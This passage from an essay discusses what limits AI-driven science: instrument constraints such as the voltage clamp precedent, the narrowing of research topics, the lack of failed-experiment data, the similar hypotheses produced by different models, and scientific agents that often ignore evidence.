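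Plesa (2026), who has spent ten years building models of how human cells age, considers instruments the tighter limit in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*. Plesa argues that biologists want measurements that are fast, keep the cell alive and cover many of its parts, but can have only two of the three. They can use glowing proteins to watch a living cell in real time, but can track only three or four proteins before the colours blend. They can get thousands of measurements by reading a cell's active genes, but they have to break the cell open and wait several days. To study change over time, they kill a new batch of cells at each time point and piece together a sequence that no single cell went through.

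If Plesa is right, some important experiments are impossible at any price, and a smarter AI with the same microscopes could not do them either. In that case, a new instrument could bring a sudden gain. Plesa's precedent is the voltage clamp, which measures the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and continuously feeds in just enough current to hold that voltage at a chosen value. The current needed shows how the channels in the membrane open and close. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the clamp to work out equations, published in 1952, that still predict nerve impulses.

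The voltage clamp controls one variable, voltage, which is unusually easy to measure and apply. A cell's state depends on thousands of variables, most of which cannot be measured or set as easily. The voltage clamp shows that the right instrument can make an obscure process predictable, but it gives little reason to expect instruments for all the other variables soon, even with AI's help.

New instruments also require physical prototypes, so faster software research speeds up their design more than it speeds up when they become available. Even an instrument that could follow every protein in a cell would not make the cell divide sooner, though it might detect the first sign of an effect after two hours instead of two weeks.

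### The case against current agents

Bisht and colleagues doubt that larger models will be enough for AI to do natural science alone. They accept that AI is already useful as a "co-scientist", with people doing at least one of the main parts of the work, and they do not dispute claims of autonomous discovery in mathematics.

AI works best where success can be measured with a number, so scientists who use it may increasingly choose problems that are easy to measure. In a study of 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent. More productive scientists may also be more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's effect.

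The training data is another problem, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and the small tricks that make a procedure work. In a 2016 study, a model trained partly on failed attempts to make certain crystals predicted the right conditions better than experienced chemists did. That result supports the criticism, but it also suggests training on failures as a remedy. Google DeepMind describes another remedy, in which laboratories give agents secure access to their old notebooks and write down their methods as "skills", which are text files of instructions for a task. Neither remedy helps with manual know-how that technicians can't put into words.

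Bisht and colleagues also tested whether different models produce similar hypotheses. They gave 12 leading models from four developers the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On the materials papers, similarity averaged 0.72 between answers from the same model and 0.64 between answers from different developers' models. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten models amounted to only 3.6. On the biology papers, these counts were 2.6 and 3.1.

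A laboratory that consults ten AI systems may therefore get much less variety than it expects and use its limited experiments to test variations of one idea. However, the study compared models only with each other, and human scientists asked to extend the same paper might also converge on similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues suspect the cause is training on human preferences, which rewards familiar answers. Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out other causes.

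Bisht and colleagues also cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 per cent. The underlying model explained 41.4 per cent of the variation in success that the analysis could account for, and the software around it only 1.5 per cent. Bisht and colleagues conclude that improving this software will not solve the problem. Someone who expects rapid progress could read the same figures as evidence that a better model would make a large difference.

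If AI research accelerated sharply, it could probably fix some of these faults without a laboratory. Developers could train for more varied ideas and give agents a lasting record of what they believe and why, which Bisht and colleagues recommend. Missing records of failures would be harder to fix, since many failures were never written down and somebody would have to repeat the experiments. The lack of physical feedback would be harder still. In Zitnik's proposal for biomedicine, AI continuously checks hypotheses against new results while scientists choose which experiments to run. Such a system would learn faster as its software improved, but it would still have to wait for each experiment to finish before learning from it.
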